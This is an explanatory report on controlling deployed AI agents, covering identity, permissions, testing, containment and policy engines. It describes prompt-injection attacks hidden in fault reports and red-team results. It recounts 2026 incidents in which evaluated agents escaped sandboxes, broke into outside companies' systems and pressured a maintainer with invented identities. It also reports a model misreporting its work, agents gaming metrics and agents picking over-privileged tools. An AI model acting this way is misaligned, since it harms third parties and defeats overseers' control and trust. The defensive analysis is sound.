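# Security and governance controls for AI agents in software and robots

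## What is a deployed AI agent, and why do ordinary software controls not cover it?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can look up a record, place an order, change a file or start a machine, then choose its next step based on the result. An agent whose actions move a robot, a vehicle or another machine is an embodied agent. An agent's deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and is responsible for its use. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards, describes companies in finance and healthcare that already run agents across organisational boundaries without continuous human supervision.

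An agent differs from older automation in that its developer specifies the conditions under which a model may choose the order of the steps, instead of fixing that order in code. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, notes that many working systems combine the two, with an agent choosing its own steps inside one stage of a fixed procedure. A buyer therefore can't tell much about how much the model decides from the word "agent" on a product.

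### The parts and the loop

The model takes in text, sometimes images, and produces text. To order a part or move a robot, it needs a harness, the software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. Some developers use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails the model works under. A tool is a function the model may request, such as "search stock" or "place order", and a tool call is a short structured message with the tool's name and the details of the request. Credentials are the keys and passwords that make other systems accept the call. Memory is whatever the harness saves from one step, or one job, to the next.

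The supply of tools for AI agents has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers public repositories for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside software. A rising share of these tools take actions rather than only read information.

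In a hypothetical example of this loop, a warehouse operator runs a maintenance agent that reads fault reports, orders parts and sends out a small wheeled robot with a camera. A worker reports that the belt on conveyor 7 is slipping and that there is a burning smell.

The harness assembles the model's first input from the deployer's standing instructions, the list of tools, notes saved from earlier jobs and the worker's report. The model responds with a tool call for the maintenance history of conveyor 7. The harness checks the call against the deployer's permission rules, runs it with the agent's credential for the maintenance database, and adds the result to the model's next input. The history shows that a technician last changed the belt fourteen months ago. The model next calls for a stock search, which finds no spare, and then for the purchase of one belt from the usual supplier, for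 $180 on the company's account. Its last call asks the software that manages the robots to send one to conveyor 7 to photograph the drive pulley. The robot's own controller plans a route and drives the robot there. When the pictures arrive, the model drafts a note for the technician about a worn pulley, the harness saves the session, and the job ends.

Anthropic describes the same cycle as planning, acting, observing and adjusting, repeated until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input. The harness normally limits the number of rounds because, as Liu points out, an agent can otherwise continue indefinitely.

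Nobody wrote that sequence of four calls in advance. Given the same report on another morning, the agent might send the robot first and order nothing. Each call was only text until the harness acted on it, which gives the deployer a chance to intervene. Surapani and colleagues say that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself.

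The harness also affects how well the agent performs. Liu describes a benchmark, WildClawBench, in which changing the harness changed the results even though the tasks and files stayed the same. A safety test of a model in one harness is therefore only limited evidence about the same model in another. Liu's comparison leaves out robots, though Liu expects several of its lessons to apply to them. Whether they do matters a lot for the last call in the warehouse job.

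### Why accounts, permissions and logs fit badly

Companies have long controlled access to their systems through two kinds of account. A user account belongs to a person, who joins the company, changes jobs and leaves. A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup, that does the same few things to the same few resources.

Suppose the warehouse gives its agent the maintenance supervisor's login. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that giving an agent one's own credentials "has quickly become a common pattern". The agent now has all of the supervisor's access rights, including many that have nothing to do with conveyors, and its orders appear under her name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) observes that no later log will separate the agent's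 actions from the person's.

Giving an agent its own service account identifies it but doesn't settle what it should be allowed to do. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which for an agent means giving it only the access its present task needs. An administrator can work out what access a backup program needs by reading its code, but can't do the same for an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST asked industry how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The easy alternative is to grant the agent broad access, which may be more than it needs.

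Even carefully granted permissions tend to be too broad, because they usually cover a whole function while the risk often lies in the details of each action. A rule that lets the warehouse agent place orders allows it to buy one belt from the usual supplier, but also to send forty motors to an address nobody recognises. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly argue that a network rule allowing an agent to reach a payments system does not settle which payments it may make. They work for a company that builds controls of this kind, and their design argument has no measured results, but the warehouse example is enough to show that a permission can allow both routine and suspicious orders.

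Agents can also be hard to keep track of, because an agent may create others, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of the job. If the warehouse agent passes a price comparison to a sub-agent, the supplier's system may receive a valid key but have no way to determine who made the original request or whether it included buying anything. A sub-agent may also exist for only a few seconds, which is too short for a registration procedure that requires a person to fill in a form. Other agents are never registered, and a technician with a shared key can build one in an afternoon. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and suspect that heavy approval procedures produce more of them.

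If NIST staff are right, less of this is new than vendors suggest. They argue that shared passwords, long-lived keys and excessive access are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", and that existing standards for short-lived, narrow credentials already handle many agent uses. That seems correct for the supervisor's login. The standards help much less with the forty motors, where the credential is valid and the function is allowed, but the problem is a choice the agent made after the administrator had gone home.

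### Where the harm comes from

Harm can start when an outsider misleads the agent, when the agent makes a mistake or does more than it should, or when the deployer gives it too much access.

An outsider, such as a contractor with a grudge, could file a fault report about conveyor 7 and add a line at the end telling the maintenance assistant to order forty drive motors for delivery to an address given in the report. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This variant is called indirect prompt injection because the contractor doesn't need access to the agent itself, only a way to write something it will read.

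The weakness comes from how language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the deployer's instructions and the contractor's report as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Training and filtering can make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule one out.

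He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. The resulting advice is to assume that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools can do, and to limit the tools accordingly. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but still tells customers that its combined safeguards are no guarantee.

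Besides attackers who inject text, *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists people who tamper with a plug-in the agent depends on, people who take over an outside service it trusts, and insiders. In the warehouse, an attacker could tamper with the stock-search tool or hijack a supplier account.

The second kind of harm can happen without an attacker. The agent may misread a 7 as a 1 and send the robot to the wrong conveyor. It may also do what it was told in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, an agent measured by how quickly it closes fault reports may mark the difficult ones as duplicates. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies, describes a similar case in which an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

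The deployer's own mistake is usually to give the agent too much access, such as a purchasing account with no spending limit, or access to every robot when the job needs only one. Excess access may do no harm for months, but it determines how much damage the other failures can cause.

People will disagree about which kind of harm has occurred. In December 2025, a service in Amazon's cloud business went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report in which unnamed insiders said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejected this account, saying that a misconfigured role had caused a very limited interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

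Both accounts can be true. Amazon is surely right that the agent could not have deleted what it had no permission to delete. But an ordinary script with the same excessive permission would have deleted the environment only if somebody had written that step into it, whereas the agent, if the insiders are right, came up with the step itself. The two explanations call for different remedies. The one Amazon names in its statement, mandatory peer review for production access, fits Amazon's explanation.

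### Security, functional safety and governance

Security is the ability of an agent and its tools to resist people who try to make them do things the deployer never allowed. Functional safety, a discipline from machine engineering, keeps a machine safe when a part of it fails, such as a sensor, a brake or a radio link. Governance determines who makes decisions, who is accountable for the results and what is recorded. An action can fully meet one of these standards and still fail another badly.

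Suppose the agent sends the robot to conveyor 7 in response to a genuine report, with valid credentials and within its permissions. A security reviewer would find nothing wrong, but if the robot's obstacle scanner has failed and the robot keeps driving, it can still hit the technician kneeling by the belt.

Suppose instead that the scanner works but the fault report is forged. A thief wants pictures of the locked cage where the warehouse keeps its expensive stock, and reports a fault next to it. The robot photographs the cage for the thief without any failure of machine safety, keeping to its speed limit and stopping for every obstacle.

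The $180 belt is the right part at the right price, and buying it involves no attacker or moving machine. But if the agent used the supervisor's login, and the company never decided who approves an agent's purchases, nobody can give an auditor a good answer about who authorised the order. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that people in the field still disagree on whether to attribute an agent's action to the human operator, the particular agent or a temporary identity for the task, so the company has no agreed answer to adopt.

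Controls can apply at five stages of an agent's working life: testing, release, operation, physical action and investigation. Testing carries its own risks. Agents left their test environments in 2026, and Anthropic lists an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. At release, the deployer decides which tools and credentials the agent gets. During operation, permission rules apply to each call, and people monitor the agent and sometimes intervene. During physical action, the robot's brakes, scanners and speed limits must work whatever the agent requests. Investigation follows when something has gone wrong, and depends on an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the agent did and who authorised it. A vendor that advertises end-to-end oversight is claiming that one set of controls covers an agent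 from testing through operation, including the robot's physical movements.

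## What should be tested before an agent is released, and how is the test itself contained?

A company that buys access to a model can usually read the developer's test results, but those come from the developer's harness, and results can be very different with another one. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how readily they attacked computers outside the assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with a commercial product's harness and standing instructions instead of a bare research set-up. A deployer's harness could also make the models behave worse, and only the deployer can test for that.

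### Ordinary jobs and forbidden outcomes

Testing starts with an inventory of every tool, the credential behind it and what that credential permits. For each tool, the tester also lists the outcomes the deployer will not accept, in terms that a script can check. "The agent must behave responsibly" is too vague for this. For the warehouse, the list might begin as follows.

| Tool | What the credential permits | Forbidden outcome | Where the tester looks |
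|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Reading and editing every record | The agent closes a report while the fault remains | Maintenance database |
| Stock search | Reading all stock and prices | Price lists leave the company | Network log |
| Purchasing | Orders of any size, to any address | An order over $500 or to an unlisted address | Supplier's order book |
| Robot dispatch | Sending any robot anywhere | A robot enters the locked cage | Robot fleet's log |

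The last column is there so that the tester doesn't have to rely on the agent's final summary, which can include an order the agent never placed or omit one it did place.

The tester next checks how the agent handles ordinary tasks. The warehouse has years of fault reports, and the technicians' records show what the right repair was. The tester replays a few hundred of these reports, several times each because the model may choose different steps on different runs. The tester then counts how often the agent orders the right part, sends the robot to the right place and asks for help when it should.

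The tester should add hostile inputs only after that, and to the same jobs, because an agent that never orders anything has a perfect security record. A weak model may also look secure because it lacks the skill to carry out an attacker's instructions, in which case the protection disappears with the next upgrade. Suppose each of 200 test reports describes a real fault and also hides an order for forty motors. With a strict filter, the agent refuses 198 of the hidden orders but deals with only 120 of the faults. With a looser filter, it refuses 190 and deals with 185. The strict filter is more secure, but it leaves so many faults unresolved that staff would be phoning the technicians directly within a week. The looser filter resolves more faults but lets through ten orders that send motors to a stranger. The tester needs both the security and task success figures, along with the share of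 runs in which the agent dealt with the fault and refused the order.

### What attacks on agents have achieved

The *Technical Blog* of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published some of the clearest early figures on prompt injection in January 2025. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent reads something containing an attacker's instruction while doing a legitimate job. The hijacking counts as a success if the agent completes the attacker's task.

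The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the most resistant models. The strongest attack already in the framework worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, using one batch of office tasks to develop them and another to test them. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the travel, chat and banking settings, although they were developed only on office tasks.

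That model is long out of date, so 81% is not a good estimate for a product on sale today. The gap between the two figures still matters because a deployer who ran only the published attacks would have seen about one in nine succeed, and would not have known that another attack worked four times in five.

CAISI also reported results for each attacker task. The average success rate across five tasks was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks were well above and below that. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often, and would let an attacker do almost anything afterwards. Stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom worked less often, though one success would be a disaster. For the warehouse, an average over "add a rude comment to the report" and "buy forty motors" would be nearly meaningless, so the tester should report the success rate for each forbidden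 outcome.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a much larger exercise. The security company Gray Swan invited the public to try to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, in settings that included coding and operating a computer. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one succeeded against each model.

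This result shows that none of the 13 models was immune, but it doesn't show how often attacks on any of them work, because one success somewhere in a quarter of a million attempts is compatible with a low failure rate. The comparisons between models are more useful to a buyer. The models differed sharply in how many attacks got through, and the more capable ones were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat a resistant model were particularly likely to work on less resistant models, but the reverse was not true. A deployer who switches to a cheaper, weaker model should therefore test it with attacks that worked on the stronger one.

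### How much a clean record proves

Most deployers hope to see no failures at all, and then have to decide what a clean record is worth. Let p be the true chance that one trial ends in a forbidden outcome. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

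(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, so the tester can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to roughly 1.6%. If the developers then fix the problem, the count has to start again on new reports. A clean rerun of the same 300 would not support the claim, because the developers have fitted the agent to those reports.

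A success rate "below 1%" is also less reassuring when someone can keep trying. If each forged report has a 1% chance of working, a contractor who files a hundred of them has a 63% chance that at least one gets through. At 0.1% per report, the chance is still almost 10%.

This bound holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are really 30 fault reports run ten times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the report, the repeats add very little, and the bound is nearer 3/30, or 10%. CAISI's figures show this kind of dependence. When its staff tried each of their five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have produced a success. The attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly in some cases and succeeded early in others. Repeats are still worth running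 because real attackers also try more than once, but a tester who wants a tighter bound should add new scenarios instead.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble what the agent will meet at work. A random sample of last year's reports meets that assumption fairly well for ordinary faults, but an attacker searches for whatever the tester left out. I doubt that any number of clean trials against a fixed list of attacks can bound the risk from an attacker who adapts, especially given the jump from 11% to 81% on one model.

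Testers can check some forbidden outcomes without statistics. If the purchasing software itself refuses orders over $500, a tester can try orders of $499, $500 and $501 and inspect the rule. The result doesn't depend on what text the model was given beforehand.

### Rehearsing failure, and the tests that got out

After trying hostile inputs, the tester deliberately causes problems, such as taking the stock database offline, letting the agent's credential expire, or submitting a report about a belt that nobody makes any more. The agent should stop and tell someone. Events at several AI developers in 2026 suggest that these tests matter a great deal, because an agent that can't finish a job by the intended route may look for another.

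The best-documented case began in ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, and switched off its usual misuse filters to see the models' full ability. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the evaluation. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the evaluation.

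The agents may have been unable to solve many of the tasks honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in messages they left for one another.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert on 19 July led its staff to stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. No rule required the on-call staff to stop the run, and they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the open internet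 the next day.

OpenAI has since written one. Responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also shut down the research model behind most of the intrusion, cut network access and put independent barriers around risky tests. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

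OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. These agents did not have to break through a barrier, because Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests, had left internet access open through a misunderstanding. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access. In the worst incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

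Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, but changed its view after a longer investigation. Anthropic (2026) reports that investigation, along with a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. When researchers replayed parts of the worst-behaved model's run with clearer signs that its targets were real, its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test exercise with no permitted solution.

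Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model internet access, after which the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had escaped a sandbox. One supplier's mistake had affected both developers' tests. Meta said little about what its model reached or what the company would change. It told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

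AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. A faulty prompt had made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

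All of these tests asked agents to break into computers, with safeguards reduced or off, so they don't measure how often a maintenance agent would do anything similar. But they show that the people running a test can be wrong about what it is connected to, and a warehouse test with a live purchasing account has the same weakness.

### Containing a test

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside testers who run its models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Testers check this before every evaluation. They also confirm that each challenge has a solution and have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. During each test, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and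 network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants the prompt to give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and could lead the model to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

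These rules don't bind ordinary customers, but the warehouse can adopt most of them with little effort. The test agent gets a dummy supplier, a copy of the maintenance database and a simulated robot. It gets no working company credentials, because even a real account with a spending limit can place real orders. Before each session, a tester tries to reach the real supplier and the real robots from inside the sandbox, and cancels the session if either responds. The rehearsal with the discontinued belt needs the most care because the tester has deliberately made the job impossible. It should run only after the barriers have passed their own check.

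Sealing a test makes it less realistic. In Anthropic's simulated replay of its worst incident, the model involved took harmful actions roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. It is hard to tell whether they would have done the same to a real target. A model that believes the warehouse's dummy supplier isn't real may behave worse or better than it would at work, so some questions can be answered only through a cautious release.

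### Release in stages, and testing again

For the warehouse, the first stage can be a trial in which the agent reads live reports and drafts calls that the harness does not run. Technicians compare the drafts with what they actually did. At 40 reports a day, 3,000 trials take 75 working days. A clean record would put an upper limit on the rate of ordinary mistakes, but it would not show how the agent handles attacks that nobody attempted. After that, the agent might place orders with a person's approval, then small orders alone, and send one robot before it can send ten. The deployer should write down beforehand which results allow the next stage and which send the agent back, because by the launch date there will be pressure to explain away bad results.

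Developers also stage releases. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model, and it expanded testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

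Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October, but OpenAI cancelled the release in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the reasons from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

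In a warehouse, the first fault might lead an agent to tell the supervisor that it had ordered one belt when it had ordered two, which the tester would catch only by checking the supplier's order book. The second might lead an agent to open an account with another supplier if the usual one was out of stock. A deployer who measured only completed repairs would have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

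OpenAI caught the regression because it compared the new model with the old one on the same qualities, and a deployer should do the same whenever the model changes. With a new model, the deployer should repeat the whole series of tests and restart the count of clean trials from zero. With a new tool, it should add the tool to the inventory and run new hostile tests of every job that can use it. A policy change, such as raising the order limit from $500 to $2,000, may require only the purchasing cases if nothing else has changed. The deployer should also review the containment. AISI admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some suppliers update a hosted model under the same name, so the deployer should fix the version in the contract or ask for notice before each change.

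## How are an agent's identity, permissions and actions limited while it runs?

Once the warehouse agent goes live, its order for a $180 conveyor belt goes through several checks before it reaches the supplier. An identity service confirms which agent is making the request. The purchasing system determines whose authority the agent is using and how far that authority extends. A policy engine, which is software that applies written rules to proposed actions, then allows, refuses or refers the order. The operating system and the network limit what the agent's programs can access while they carry out the order. A forged order for forty motors could pass every check except the policy engine's, while the operating system might be the only check that stops a script from copying the company's files.

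### Proving which agent is asking

The harness runs as an ordinary program on a server, and engineers already know how to identify such programs. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, a helper program called a sidecar runs next to the agent and requests a credential for it. The identity service checks facts that the agent can't choose for itself, such as where it is running and under which account, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. When the agent connects to another system, both sides prove that they hold the right cryptographic keys. The other system takes the agent's name from that exchange rather than from the request, where the agent could give any name.

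A thief who copies a credential that expires after five minutes has at most five minutes to use it, whereas a fixed key works until someone changes it, which may take years. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed keys an "antipattern" for agents. It was written as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and one of the task force's working groups has since adopted it and continued it under a new name. The draft gives each agent exactly one identifier and requires an expiry time on every credential. When an agent acts for a person, its access token names both of them. If an agent ordered a belt for a supervisor, the purchasing log would then show that the agent placed the order on the supervisor's behalf, whereas a shared login would show only the supervisor.

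Sub-agents that exist for a few seconds need a quicker way to register. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, proposes that the platform running the agents vouch for them. The supplier's system would establish trust in the platform's published keys once, then accept any agent that presents a statement signed by the platform. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns.

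These identity controls don't protect against prompt injection. An agent that follows a contractor's hidden instruction is still running on the right machine under the right account, so its sidecar keeps renewing its credential.

### Passing on less authority each time

The maintenance supervisor can order anything in the catalogue, edit every record and read supplier contracts. The agent needs only a small part of that access, and a sub-agent that compares belt prices needs even less. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, limits a delegate to a subset of what the delegator may do, possibly under added conditions. Surapani and colleagues warn that agents often delegate implicitly by handing over a task, and argue that delegation should be explicit and limited.

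Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the rule a mathematical form. A scope S has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may see, and the combinations of actions X it must never perform. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the sub-agent gets

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that are in both its parent's scope and its own role, and it is bound by the prohibitions of both. Suppose the warehouse agent may read the stock list and supplier records, and the price-comparison role covers the stock list and the public web. The sub-agent can then read only the stock list. It can't browse the web, even though its role allows it, because the warehouse agent had no web access to pass on. Since a sub-agent never has more permissions than its parent,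 authority can't grow however long the chain becomes. Muruaga also adds budgets, including one for irreversible actions, and counts what earlier agents in the chain have used against each delegate's budget. He proves that with both the permission rule and the budgets, the set of resources a hijacked agent can reach never grows down the chain.

The proof assumes that some component can compare two scopes, which is difficult between companies. *AI Identity* notes that the systems receiving these requests have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If the warehouse grants "parts procurement" and the supplier's software supports only "order:create", neither company's system can mechanically check whether the second permission is narrower than the first. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes a formal result that one unverifiable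 agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent downstream.

Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions doesn't limit what several sub-agents do together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two sub-agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. The remedy is a shared counter on which each sub-agent reserves its purchase before making it. The check and the reservation happen in a single step so that two sub-agents can't both claim the last allowed purchase.

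Retries cause the same problem. Suppose the connection drops after the agent orders the belt, and the agent orders again. Ordinary software attaches the same reference number to both attempts so the supplier can recognise the repeat. An agent may change its plan after the failure, perhaps by splitting the order or trying another tool, and the supplier then sees a new order. Withdrawing the agent's permission would block another attempt, but somebody would still have to ask the supplier whether the first order went through.

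Limits can also be lost when one system translates them for another. The deployer may have approved one belt from the usual supplier at up to $500, but if the credential contains only "may place orders", the purchasing system will correctly validate it and accept an order for forty motors. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is that the approved policy must allow everything the technical controls allow, once that is described in the policy's terms. Either the credential must carry the missing details, or the deployer must check them before the request leaves the company. Surapani and colleagues mention an extension of OAuth, a common authorisation standard, that can carry details of a specific transaction.

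Deployers also can't rely on agents to use as little access as possible. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents can choose a more powerful tool even though one with fewer privileges is enough for the job. Mainstream agents commonly chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after the weaker one temporarily failed. Prompts telling them to prefer the weaker tool helped only a little after such failures. A warehouse agent whose stock search times out might therefore switch to the inventory administrator's tool, which can also delete stock. The simplest remedy is to withhold that tool when the agent is handling routine faults.

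### The policy decision

The agent now has a proven identity and limited authority, and it proposes an action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the decision about it as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, with its registered purpose and owner. P is the path of steps the agent has completed on this task. The proposed next action is s*, and Σ is a shared state that records relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which have read confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy, though most practical rules return only 0 or 1. The same inputs must always give the same output, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later.

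An ordinary permission is a policy that depends only on A and the type of action in s*. A rule with a $500 limit also depends on the details of s*. A rule that the agent must check stock before ordering depends on P, and a rule that concerns two agents depends on Σ. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never order without checking stock", makes some paths less likely but can't stop the agent from taking them, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

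When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

which they describe as the chance that the action breaks at least one of them. The engine lets the action through, pauses it for a warning or a person's approval, or blocks it, depending on v. With ten policies that each return 0.05, v is about 0.40, so an engine that blocks at 0.3 would refuse an action that no single policy found worrying. The formula is also correct only if the policies' violations are independent. Two rules about the same danger, each scoring 0.5, give 0.75 although the second adds no information. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has enough labelled data to turn such scores into real probabilities, and they recommend running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have blocked.

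Kaptein and Khan's paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and both work at Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this kind. The more modest part of their argument doesn't depend on the probabilities. To apply a rule that mentions earlier steps, the engine needs information about those steps. For most rules, it can keep a few running values, such as the most sensitive data read so far, instead of the whole history.

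*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) discusses two widely used policy languages, Rego and Cedar. Both can permit or prohibit actions and refuse any action that no rule permits, but neither has a built-in way to attach a duty to a permission, such as "the agent may install this program but must then notify the head of security". The paper's prototype can do this. When it permits an action, it records the duty and a deadline, and it raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline, though it can't force the agent to carry out the duty. It also applies a ban on health records to every record type that the company's data model classifies as a health record, including types added later. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, a short delay for an agent that already waits for a language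 model at every step.

### Two permitted steps that form a forbidden sequence

The warehouse agent is allowed to read supplier records to check prices and delivery terms, and to email outside addresses to answer suppliers' questions. The records also include bank details. A contractor files a report about a slipping belt and adds that, to claim the warranty, the agent should send the supplier's bank details to an address at the end of the report. A fraudster could use those details to produce convincing fake invoices.

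An ordinary permission check approves both steps because the agent is allowed to read supplier records and send email. Suppose the company labels its data for sensitivity from 0 to 10 and gives bank details an 8. When the agent reads the record, the policy engine stores the 8 in the shared state. Whenever the agent proposes to send something outside the company, one of the policies in Kaptein and colleagues' paper divides the highest sensitivity read so far by 10. The email therefore scores 0.8, and an engine with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. The same email would have scored 0 if the agent had sent it before opening the record.

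The path policy would refuse the email without inspecting its contents, so it would block even an account number spelled out in words, which a filter that looks for account numbers might miss. But it would also refuse an innocent email asking the supplier when the belt will arrive. The company could exempt addresses on its list of suppliers, but this would fail if an attacker took over a supplier's mailbox.

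Information-flow control is more precise because it attaches the restriction to the data itself and follows the data through later processing. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system that separates planning from data handling and uses an interpreter to track which values depend on which others. An email about a delivery date can go out because it doesn't depend on any bank details. Information-flow control takes more work to build, and its accuracy depends on correct labels. Neither method would protect an unlabelled supplier record.

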